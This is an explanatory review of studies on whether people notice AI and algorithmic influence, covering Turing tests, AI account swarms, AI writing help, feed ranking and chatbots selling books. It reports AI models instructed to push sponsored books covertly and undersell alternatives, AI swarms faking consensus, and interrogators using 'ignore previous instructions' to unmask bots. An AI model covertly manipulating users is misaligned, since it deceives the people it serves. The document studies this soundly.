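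Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The interrogators saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes. The researchers gave some models only background information about the game and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were trying.

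The researchers later repeated the test with 205 new participants and a 15-minute limit. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

| Machine | Persona | Time limit | Interrogators who chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
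| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

Interrogators who could find no difference between the person and the machine would pick the machine as the human half the time. Those who met GPT-4.5 with its persona picked it 73% of the time, so they did detect a difference, but they misread it. The machine fitted their idea of how a person chats better than the actual person did, much as some AI-generated faces look more human to people than photographs of real faces do.

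Extra time may have helped participants a little. LLaMa scored 56% overall in both tests, but the longer test used only participants from the online pool, against whom LLaMa had won 65% of its games in the five-minute test. The top score fell from 73% to 59%, but this is harder to interpret because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5.

The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either undergraduates or online participants. Bergen, quoted by Dolan, suggests that the models could act human but were less able to work out what that would require.

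That limit may no longer hold. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test run in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. The researchers gave the model the description of the experiment that participants received and had it write its own instructions for playing a human. They expected it to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In earlier research with human players, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

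The model passed. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the result shows little more than that Finnish was no great obstacle to the model.

The reasons the Finnish judges gave after each answer are more informative. Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of reason by subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by the total, so guessing would score about zero. Reasons based on language, especially colloquial expressions, scored −0.35. One judge took the machine for the human because it had left out a comma and used a word like "gonna". Reasons based on signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes, scored 0.14. Reasons based on knowledge of language models scored 0.29, though that result falls just short of statistical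 significance.

Informality also misled the reader who could not detect o1-pro, and Jones and Bergen built their persona around slang. Many people seem to picture AI writing as stiff and correct, which is how a chatbot writes by default. An operator can make it write informally with one line of instructions, which can mislead readers who take informality as a sign of a human author.

In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, perhaps because the models were trained on so much writing about them. Interrogators were right most often when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

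Jones and Bergen also found that frequent chatbot users were not consistently better at the test. This seems to conflict with the results of Russell and colleagues, but the two studies measured different kinds of experience. Someone who edits a chatbot's prose for a living has learned what it looks like, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may not have. The studies also used different material. An article of several hundred words is long enough to contain favourite words and a formulaic ending, but a typical game had only eight short messages, in a style chosen to avoid those habits.

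Copying a particular person is harder than passing for a stranger. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had the researcher's friends and colleagues chat with it. They chose the system over a human friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also banned questions that a suspicious friend would ask, such as what someone had given the interrogator for a birthday.

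### Meeting an account online

An interrogator in a Turing test knows that one of two partners is a machine, and their only task is to find out which. Someone reading a forum comment has no such warning, no genuine person beside it for comparison, and no idea what share of the accounts are machines. The tactics associated with the best scores, such as sending a string of random letters, are also rude, and few people would use them on a stranger who was telling a personal story.

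Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier online game in which players had no comparison to make but still knew they might be talking to a bot. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a bot. They correctly identified their partner in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a bot. People would presumably miss more bots in a setting where it never occurs to them that they might be talking to one.

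Checking an account's history can help a reader spot an invented person. A model that poses as a student in a year of posts has more chances to contradict itself about details such as where the student lives than it would in a five-minute conversation. But a model that keeps notes on its character can stay consistent.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the people who read and answered these accounts. Unlike a Turing test, a field experiment of this kind can in principle test whether people notice AI without being prompted, but the people involved have no chance to refuse to take part.

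The Zurich study is unpublished and has not been through a journal's review, so its results deserve less weight than those of the experiments above. Even a published version would not fully establish whether users noticed, because a user who suspects an account may accuse it openly, complain privately to a moderator or scroll on, and only the accusation leaves a public trace. Researchers would also need to know how often users accuse human accounts of being bots, as a baseline like the control group in the deepfake study by Lewis and colleagues.

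### Invented crowds

A group of invented people can make an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, warns of groups of AI agents that coordinate, join communities, imitate how people behave there and fabricate consensus.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, defines a swarm more exactly as a group of agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common aim with some independence from their operators. A botnet that posts the same slogan from a thousand accounts does not qualify, and neither does a set of distinct characters whose posts are directed by a human team. According to the paper, the components of swarms are emerging, but nobody has yet shown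 that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

Faked agreement works because people reasonably treat genuine agreement as evidence. Suppose a reader is undecided about a claim, and each commenter has a 60% chance of endorsing it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 60%. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, to about 58 to 1, or 98%. If a single operator wrote all ten, they count as at most one endorsement, and the reader's estimate should be no higher than 60%.

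Spotting some of the fakes does not solve this. A reader who correctly dismisses three of the ten accounts still sees seven that appear to agree, which would justify a probability of about 94% if they were independent. To reach the right answer, she has to realise that the accounts have a common source, which no single comment can show her. Identical text posted by many accounts used to be one sign of a common source, but a language model can phrase the same argument differently for each invented person.

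AI can fabricate whole discussions too. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell human group conversations from ones that a model had written. They did worse with conversations generated by Llama 3 70B than with those generated by GPT-4o. Length had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected longer conversations to be easier to judge because they offer more chances to notice a pattern. Every speaker in the generated conversations was artificial. A swarm of AI accounts that joined an existing forum would mix with real members, whose sincere replies would make the thread more convincing.

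### Real people whose words are not entirely theirs

Often a real person holds the opinion and has asked a model to help write it down. Detection software is less accurate on such text than on fully generated text. In a sample that Desai and colleagues used, their best detector identified the AI prose in 96.5% of documents when a model had supplied both the ideas and the words, but in 81.2% when the ideas came from a person. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted even very light AI edits as AI prose.

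Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied how AI help affects the impression a writer makes. In five experiments, 2,939 people in the United Kingdom wrote about political proposals, 11,091 others rated the texts, and another 8,798 took part in tests of trust and persuasion.

In the main experiment, each writer rated a proposal from 0 to 100, listed reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. The writer could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between the two. Separate readers, who were not told about AI, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 characteristics.

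The AI versions changed the average impression on all 29. On 100-point scales, writers seemed 23.4 points more informative, 9.6 more optimistic, 7.8 more confident and 4.5 more extreme in their opinions, and 3.7 points less angry. The odds that readers placed them in a higher education bracket rose about fivefold, and readers more often took them for native English speakers with high incomes. The changes were largest when the model had only the numerical rating, but they remained when it had the writer's full paragraph and only had to rewrite it.

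Writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63%. They had already written their own paragraph, so they probably didn't choose the AI version out of laziness. Just over half of those who chose it said it reflected their opinion better.

That answer makes "distortion" a questionable word, because Röttger and colleagues compare the AI paragraph with the impression made by the writer's own paragraph, which may itself be misleading. A well-informed person who writes badly could come across more accurately with help. But a paragraph that makes a non-native speaker sound like a native one gives a false impression, however well it puts her argument. And when the researchers asked writers about various changes, most did not want to seem more extreme.

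To test whether writers just hadn't noticed, the researchers warned a new group that AI tends, for example, to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it, and the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence overstates their view, so people may have believed the warning and still found nothing wrong with their own paragraph.

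Changing the model's behaviour was more effective, although instructing it to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. When the researchers generated several versions and used a trained program to pick the one predicted to shift the writer's position least, the added extremity fell by more than half. But the share of writers who preferred the AI text also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%, because the selected versions made the writers seem less clear and less confident. A company that wants people to like its writing assistant therefore has little reason to make this change.

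Readers acted on the impressions they formed. In one experiment, they had 20 pence and could send any part of it to a paragraph's author. The researchers told them that the author would receive triple whatever they sent and could return some of it, so sending more showed more trust. On average, readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. The difference was 0.58 pence where the AI had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.49 pence where it had changed this a lot. Texts that gave a more distorted impression of the writer were also more persuasive.

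A reader who correctly suspects AI help cannot simply subtract its effect, because the effect depends on how the person wrote without it. Writers who had seemed among the least confident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained fewer than three. The finished paragraphs sounded more alike than the originals, so readers could learn less from them about how sure each writer was.

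## Reordered feeds and altered screens

A curated feed can give a reader the wrong idea of what is going on by leaving posts out, even if every post she sees is genuine. Unlike a fake photograph or an invented comment, such a feed contains nothing false for a careful reader to find.

Suppose journalists publish 100 true reports about a new hospital, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable, and a feed shows a reader 16 favourable reports and 4 unfavourable ones. She concludes that about 80% of the news about the hospital is favourable. If 80 of the 100 reports had been favourable and the feed had picked 20 at random, the most likely result would have been the same 16 and 4. She therefore cannot tell from the screen alone whether the feed filtered the reports or most of them were favourable.

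A short formula shows why:

odds on the screen = odds among all reports × filter ratio

The filter ratio is the chance that the feed shows a favourable report divided by the chance that it shows an unfavourable one. Here the feed shows 32% of the favourable reports and 8% of the unfavourable ones, so the ratio is 4, and even odds among all reports become 4 to 1 on the screen. The reader would see the same 4 to 1 odds if all reports were 4 to 1 favourable and there was no filter (a ratio of 1), or if they were 2 to 1 favourable and the ratio was 2. The reader sees only the product of the odds and the ratio, and countless pairs give the same product.

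If she knew that the filter favoured good news four to one, she could divide the number of favourable reports by four and recover the even split. A rough idea of the filter would help less. If she guessed two to one, she would still think that two-thirds of the reports were favourable. If she knew only that 80 reports were missing, the true share of favourable reports could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. If she read more of the same feed and saw 160 favourable reports and 40 unfavourable ones, she would become more confident of the wrong answer.

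A reader could check the feed against an unfiltered sample. Suppose she picks ten reports at random from a newspaper archive and finds that five are favourable. If 80% of all reports were favourable, she would find five or fewer only about 3% of the time, so ten reports are enough to cast serious doubt on the feed. The same reasoning applies to search results, or to a shopping assistant that leaves out some products. In each case, the reader will look for a second sample only if she already suspects a filter.

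### What users know about ranking

In the mid-2010s, many Facebook users did not know that the site filtered their News Feed. *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) describes an informal survey in which almost no one knew about the filtering, and says that even some graduate students in computer science were unaware of it. A prize-winning professor of medicine asked why Facebook would filter the feed.

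Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, tested this more carefully with 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something public, then asked whether the post would appear in their feed. From this and related questions, they judged that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that their feed was filtered. With so few people, the true figure could be from about 47% to 76% because of sampling error alone.

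The unaware participants had noticed that some friends' posts were missing. Some thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Others thought a friend had stopped posting, had left Facebook, or did not consider them close enough to share things with. So people can notice a filter's effects and still blame a friend for them.

Most of the 15 who knew about the filter had worked it out themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others, or had compared their feed with friends' pages. Seven had reasoned that Facebook had too much material for one feed. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news.

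The aware participants used Facebook an average of 27 times a day, compared with seven for the others. All the aware participants had adjusted their feed settings, and everyone who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Years of membership, number of friends and the share of posts that Facebook hid made no noticeable difference to awareness. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with a feed, not just see it, to discover the filter. That may be right, but the adjusted settings are weak evidence for it, because people who already know about a filter have more reason to open the settings.

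The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to what Facebook had selected. Several were shocked, and one compared it to waking up in *The Matrix*. But when participants could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden", and more than half came to appreciate the filter. They were much less happy with whose posts it showed, and moved 43% of their friends to a different category.

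Filters have since become easier to notice. By 2023, X (formerly Twitter) offered a "For you" tab, which an algorithm ranks, and a "Following" tab, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. A user who reads the labels can tell that one tab involves selection, but not what kind of post the ranking favours or by how much. She needs to know both to correct for it.

People are also poor at recognising how a ranking affects their own choices. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts. Each screenshot held ten posts, and participants chose one to three they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different places.

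A post in sixth to tenth place had about 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same post at the top. For example, if 25% of people would choose a post in first place, about 17% would choose it lower down. But when asked how they had made their choices, only 27 of the 585 participants (4.6%) ticked the position of the post, while 550 ticked its content.

These answers may be correct. Someone who reads from the top and stops after finding three interesting posts did choose them for their content. But the order determined which posts she considered first, and she could see its effect only by imagining the same feed arranged differently, which few people have reason to do.

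In this experiment, posts placed higher in the feed got more attention, but position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people found them. That result covers only the top ten places in a static picture of a feed. Still, a filter like the one in the hospital example can work through attention alone, because the reports are true and the reader has good reason to believe each one.

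Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that users may not notice when their feed drifts away from what they want. They ran a ten-day trial with 15 viewers of YouTube Shorts. Viewers who were prompted to reflect on their feed while they watched refined their stated preferences 11.5 times on average. Those who had to take the initiative did so 0.14 times on average, although they wanted to see only a fifth of the videos in their feeds. The trial was tiny, and some of the unprompted viewers forgot that the tool existed, so it is better evidence about inertia than about whether people notice the drift.

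### Experiments on live feeds

Researchers find filters much as the observant Facebook users did, by comparing feeds. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group that included nearly two million daily active accounts, chosen at random, whose feeds had no personalised ranking. The comparison showed that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, a difference users could not have seen from their own feeds alone.

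For years, such experiments needed the platform's cooperation. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, published in 2014, as an early case. The researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study whether emotions spread through a social network. The controversy that followed drew attention to Facebook's ranking, but the experiment did not measure whether users could tell that their feeds had been altered.

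In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed users' X feeds without the platform's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that intercepts the "For you" feed before it reaches the screen, sends the posts to a language model for scoring, and puts them in a new order. The work later appeared in *Science*.

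The researchers used the model to check political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment began.

In July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, the researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the United States who used X and had at least 5% political content in their feeds. Of these, 1,256 completed the study. For the first three days, the extension only recorded what participants saw. For the next seven, it changed the feeds of the treated participants, while the control groups kept X's own order.

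One experiment moved an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. The other inserted an average of 11 hostile posts a day, taken from the feeds of participants on the same political side, and raised exposure by 23%. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) and answered an open question about whether the extension had affected their experience of X.

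| Experiment | People who finished | Change in warmth compared with controls (95% interval) | Treated people who noticed no effect | Controls who noticed no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) | 72.9% | 73.7% |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Two degrees is still a small change on a 100-point scale, and both intervals come close to zero. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because feelings moved in opposite directions when the researchers changed the feed in opposite directions. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, with differences of 3.24 and −2.56 degrees.

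In those surveys, participants also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about five points more when they saw more. The survey after the experiment showed no significant change in emotions. The researchers measured warmth only the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

Overall, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect, but this figure includes the control groups, whose feeds the researchers had not reordered. Treated participants were almost as likely as controls to say they had noticed nothing, with differences of 3.0 and 0.8 percentage points.

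About three quarters of the controls said they had noticed nothing. Some of the rest may have had real changes in mind, because the extension added surveys to everyone's feed and a delay of about three seconds when it first loaded. Others called their experience positive, often for reasons unrelated to the extension. About 4% of participants mentioned seeing more political content, but they were spread evenly across the groups, and the approaching election could explain what they saw. Without a control group, the researchers might have mistaken such remarks for successful detection.

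The researchers also trained a program to guess from the wording of each answer whether its writer had been in a treated or a control group. Its guesses were about as accurate as chance. A small minority may still have noticed. The larger experiment had roughly 360 people in each group, so the three-point difference has a margin of error of about six points either way. Up to nine in a hundred treated people could therefore have noticed something that the controls did not.

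Participants had also agreed to the study and installed the extension themselves, so they had reason to be suspicious of their feeds. In one way this makes the result more striking, because their answers still gave no sign of what the software had done. But the researchers asked participants a general question about their experience. A direct question, such as whether they had seen more or fewer angry political posts than usual, might have revealed more.

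The changes were also hard to spot. A post moved far down the feed leaves no gap, and participants could not see the order that X had originally chosen. The typical participant in the second experiment got only about five extra hostile posts a day, in a feed that already contained many.

In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers tracked the posts that Twitter users loaded for a week, then randomly restricted each user to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline. The restriction significantly changed how people behaved on Twitter but had little effect on their overall perceptions of it.

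### Replacing posts on a real page

A browser extension can replace a post's content as easily as it can move the post. Mao and colleagues built one for Reddit's older desktop site. When a participant opens a chosen page, the extension replaces the title, text, picture, author, vote count and comments, and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. It can also intercept votes and comments, so that a participant sees her vote register on the screen but Reddit never receives it.

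To test how convincing this was, the researchers recruited people online in late 2024 and analysed the answers of 219. Some saw two genuine posts from r/funny, a section of Reddit for jokes, and others saw replacements at the same web addresses. The researchers warned some people in each group that the posts might have been altered. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate whether the buttons, layout or content had seemed different or altered, and whether they had noticed nothing unusual.

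The ratings did not differ significantly between genuine and replaced posts, and the warning made no significant difference. Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists, so the researchers also tested for and ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation or more, both in the whole sample and among the people they had warned.

However, they chose that threshold after collecting the data, and it is generous. A difference of half a standard deviation corresponds to a d' of 0.5, at which an unbiased viewer would be right 60% of the time. That is better than the 55.5% people averaged across the deepfake experiments in *As good as chance*. The posts could therefore have passed as equivalent even if participants were as good at spotting the replacements as people usually are at spotting deepfakes. Among the people they had warned, the comparison also included only 58 participants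 in one group and 49 in the other.

The study used a genuine text post that its owner had deleted, so people in the "authentic" group saw a page marked "deleted" and "removed", with the comments still underneath. That page may have looked stranger than its replacement. If so, it would have raised that group's oddness ratings and hidden any suspicion that the replacement caused.

The replacements were real posts from r/funny, not AI-written ones, so the experiment tested the substitution more than the content. Two jokes from one section of Reddit cannot show how people would react to a substituted news report that contradicted something they knew.

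In the published screenshots, the replacement text post is about a museum's website, but the address bar still contains the title of the original post, about embarrassing T-shirt ideas for a friend. A reader who compared the two could have caught the substitution. The ratings don't show whether anybody did, but they suggest that few people check an address against the text below it, even after a warning.

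People often judge a page by where they found it, which is reasonable when they typed the address themselves. An extension of this kind makes that habit unreliable, because the page really does come from Reddit and the extension changes it afterwards, on the reader's own computer. Reloading the page in the same browser would not remove the changes, but the reader could avoid them by opening it on a phone without the extension.

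### How much ranking matters

Whether people notice ranking would matter little if it had no influence on what they think. The best evidence that it has none comes from large experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. The researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content those users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Another experiment showed people less content from like-minded sources and also found no effect on polarisation.

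Piccardi and colleagues suggest that earlier changes to feeds were too broad. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others, and posts from the other party may be civil or insulting. Showing people more from the other side had reduced polarisation in one experiment and increased it in another. Piccardi and colleagues instead selected posts for their hostility, and found an effect. Their experiment shows what a feed designed that way could do, but it is weaker evidence of what X's own ranking does.

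Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, 76% used the default ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Because the researchers assigned feeds at random within both groups, they could measure the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off.

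Switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which matches the Meta result. Switching it on did. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
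- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

Party loyalty and feelings towards the parties did not change significantly in either direction. These may change more slowly than opinions on particular issues. If so, experiments that mainly measure polarisation could miss the effects that ranking does have.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, so turning ranking off would not remove them.

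This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The researchers randomly assigned which feed people used during the study, not which one they had used before. Choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, so people who had chosen it may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how they respond to political posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference, but traits such as a desire for control could still contribute to it.

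Other results from the same platform are another reason not to treat its ranking as one fixed influence. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* also found less news in the algorithmic timeline than in the chronological one, but the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. Both findings can be true, since a feed can show better news articles and more activists at once. They may also reflect different versions of the algorithm, which platforms can change at any time, even during a study, without telling the researchers.

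Meta's experiments therefore show that removing the ranking for a while does not undo any effects it has already had, but they don't rule out such effects. The effects on X were modest and appear to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. But a five-point shift on a current political question after seven weeks of ordinary use is enough to matter in a close election if it holds outside the sample.

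Participants in the X study knew which feed they were using, so the study cannot show whether they would have noticed the ranking on their own. It does show a problem with using the "Following" tab to check what the ranked feed hides. Ranking can influence both tabs, so they could look reassuringly alike. Among people who switched ranking on for the study, the "Following" tab contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it did among people who kept ranking off, although this estimate comes from a small part of the sample.

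## Hidden steering by AI assistants

A feed arranges what other people wrote, but an assistant also does the writing. When a reader asks a chatbot for a novel about the sea, it picks a few books out of thousands, ranks them and describes each in its own words. In search results, she would see blurbs from different publishers and could skip anything marked as an advertisement. The chatbot gives her one answer, and she doesn't see what it would have said without a commercial incentive.

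### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe persuasion as transparent guidance through logical arguments and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covert influence that serves a hidden objective, often by exploiting a person's biases or emotional weaknesses. By these definitions, a friend who recommends a sofa without mentioning that the shop pays her is manipulating, even if everything she says about the sofa is true. If she disclosed the payment and then argued for the sofa, she would be persuading.

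On a rival view, manipulation can be completely open. A mother who wants her son to cancel his holiday may remind him of everything she has given up for him. He knows what she wants and how she is trying to get it, but he may still cancel out of guilt. On this view, her reminder is manipulative because it puts pressure on him instead of giving him a reason.

Some definitions of manipulation require it to be hidden, so it ends as soon as the target sees it. Under definitions that allow it to be open, someone might see exactly what an assistant is doing and still go along with it, and only an experiment can show how often that happens.

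### A chatbot with books to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in two parts in January and February 2026 with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

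Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The rest talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and usually showed five books at a time. There were four versions of the chatbot:

- The first put the sponsored book at the front but gave it its ordinary description.
- The second had instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never mention the sponsorship.
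- The third pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the books.
- The fourth had instructions to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
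| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The chat format itself made little difference. The chatbot that only put sponsored books first did not do significantly better than the search page. The large increase came when the model had instructions to persuade.

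The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower among participants who saw the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may help somewhat. More than half of the participants who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent. Compared with only putting the sponsored book first, pushing it openly raised its share of choices by 34 percentage points, and pushing it covertly raised it by 14. Telling the chatbot to be subtle therefore removed about 60% of the added influence, along with about two-thirds of the added suspicion, measured by the share of people who noticed bias. With groups of about 400 people, the true reductions could easily be equal, so the covert approach may have aroused less suspicion mainly because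 the chatbot did less persuading.

A real seller might not face such a steep trade-off. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot often had to promote a book that did not suit the reader. Salvi and colleagues point out that an advertiser who matched products to people could do better.

Some models may also be more persuasive than others. The share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5 when the chatbot pushed openly, and from 29% with DeepSeek v3.2 to 51% with Gemini 3 Pro when it hid its intent. None of the differences between models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition, too few to rule out real differences.

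After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. It does suggest that people who had been steered liked their books about as much as the others did. But the average book cost $7.40, and most people in every condition preferred a dollar, which suggests that conviction was generally weak.

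The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, but by an insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. About one in six people who had kept the book after using the openly pushing chatbot now took the dollar. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels all along, so they must have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

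The researchers asked participants not to look up the books on the web, which probably made the chatbots more effective by removing the easiest independent check. Shoppers at home could read reviews, although they might not bother for a seven-dollar book.

### What the detection score measures

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of every book from their session and ticked the ones they thought the chatbot or search page had favoured. Their detection score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, so a participant who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Participants who said no scored zero.

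About 22% of people who used the persuading chatbot said they had noticed bias, and on average 80% of the books those people ticked were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the chatbot's average score of 17.9%. The score doesn't measure what share of the sponsored books people spotted, because someone who saw three sponsored books and ticked only one of them, and no other books, would still score 100%.

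The share of people who noticed any bias is a simpler and more informative measure, because it shows that the low scores came mostly from people who saw nothing wrong. Those who suspected the chatbot was trying to persuade them could usually tell which books it was promoting.

Even this simpler share cannot be interpreted without a false alarm rate, meaning the share of people who would report bias in an honest assistant. The experiment does not provide one, because every condition contained some promotion. The two conditions closest to an honest assistant only moved sponsored books to the front, and about 11% of people in them reported bias. On the search page, only 24% of the books these people ticked were sponsored, little more than the 20% expected from guessing. Many of them may have been objecting to something else, such as results that all came from one genre.

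Treating the 10.7% for the chatbot that only changed the order of the books as the false alarm rate gives a d' of only about 0.5 for the chatbot that pushed openly and 0.2 for the one that concealed it. But if some of that 10.7% had really noticed the order, the true false alarm rate is lower, and people detect persuasion better than these figures suggest.

The ticked books also suggest that some people noticed the concealed chatbot's bias, although the share who reported bias was not significantly higher than in the conditions without persuasion. On average, 68% of the books ticked by the 59 people who did report it were sponsored, far more than guessing would produce. Some may have noticed only after being asked, when they looked down the list and remembered which book the chatbot had described most enthusiastically.

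### Underselling the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' tactics into eleven kinds, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three AI models labelled every description, and a tactic counted only if all three identified it.

The chatbots that openly pushed sponsored books described almost all of them with superlatives and emotional language, and often told readers that the books matched their tastes. They seldom relied on false claims to do this. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others.

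The chatbots also made unsponsored books sound less attractive. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books, and flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. On average, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

Suppose the chatbot gives the reader who wanted a sea novel ninety words on why one book is perfect for her, and says of another only that it is a naval adventure some readers find slow. Both descriptions may be true, and if she checks the second book's reviews, she will find readers who thought it slow. But readers may have found the first book slow too, and she has no reason to look for a complaint the chatbot left out. As with the filtered reports about the hospital, true information misleads her because it is presented unevenly.

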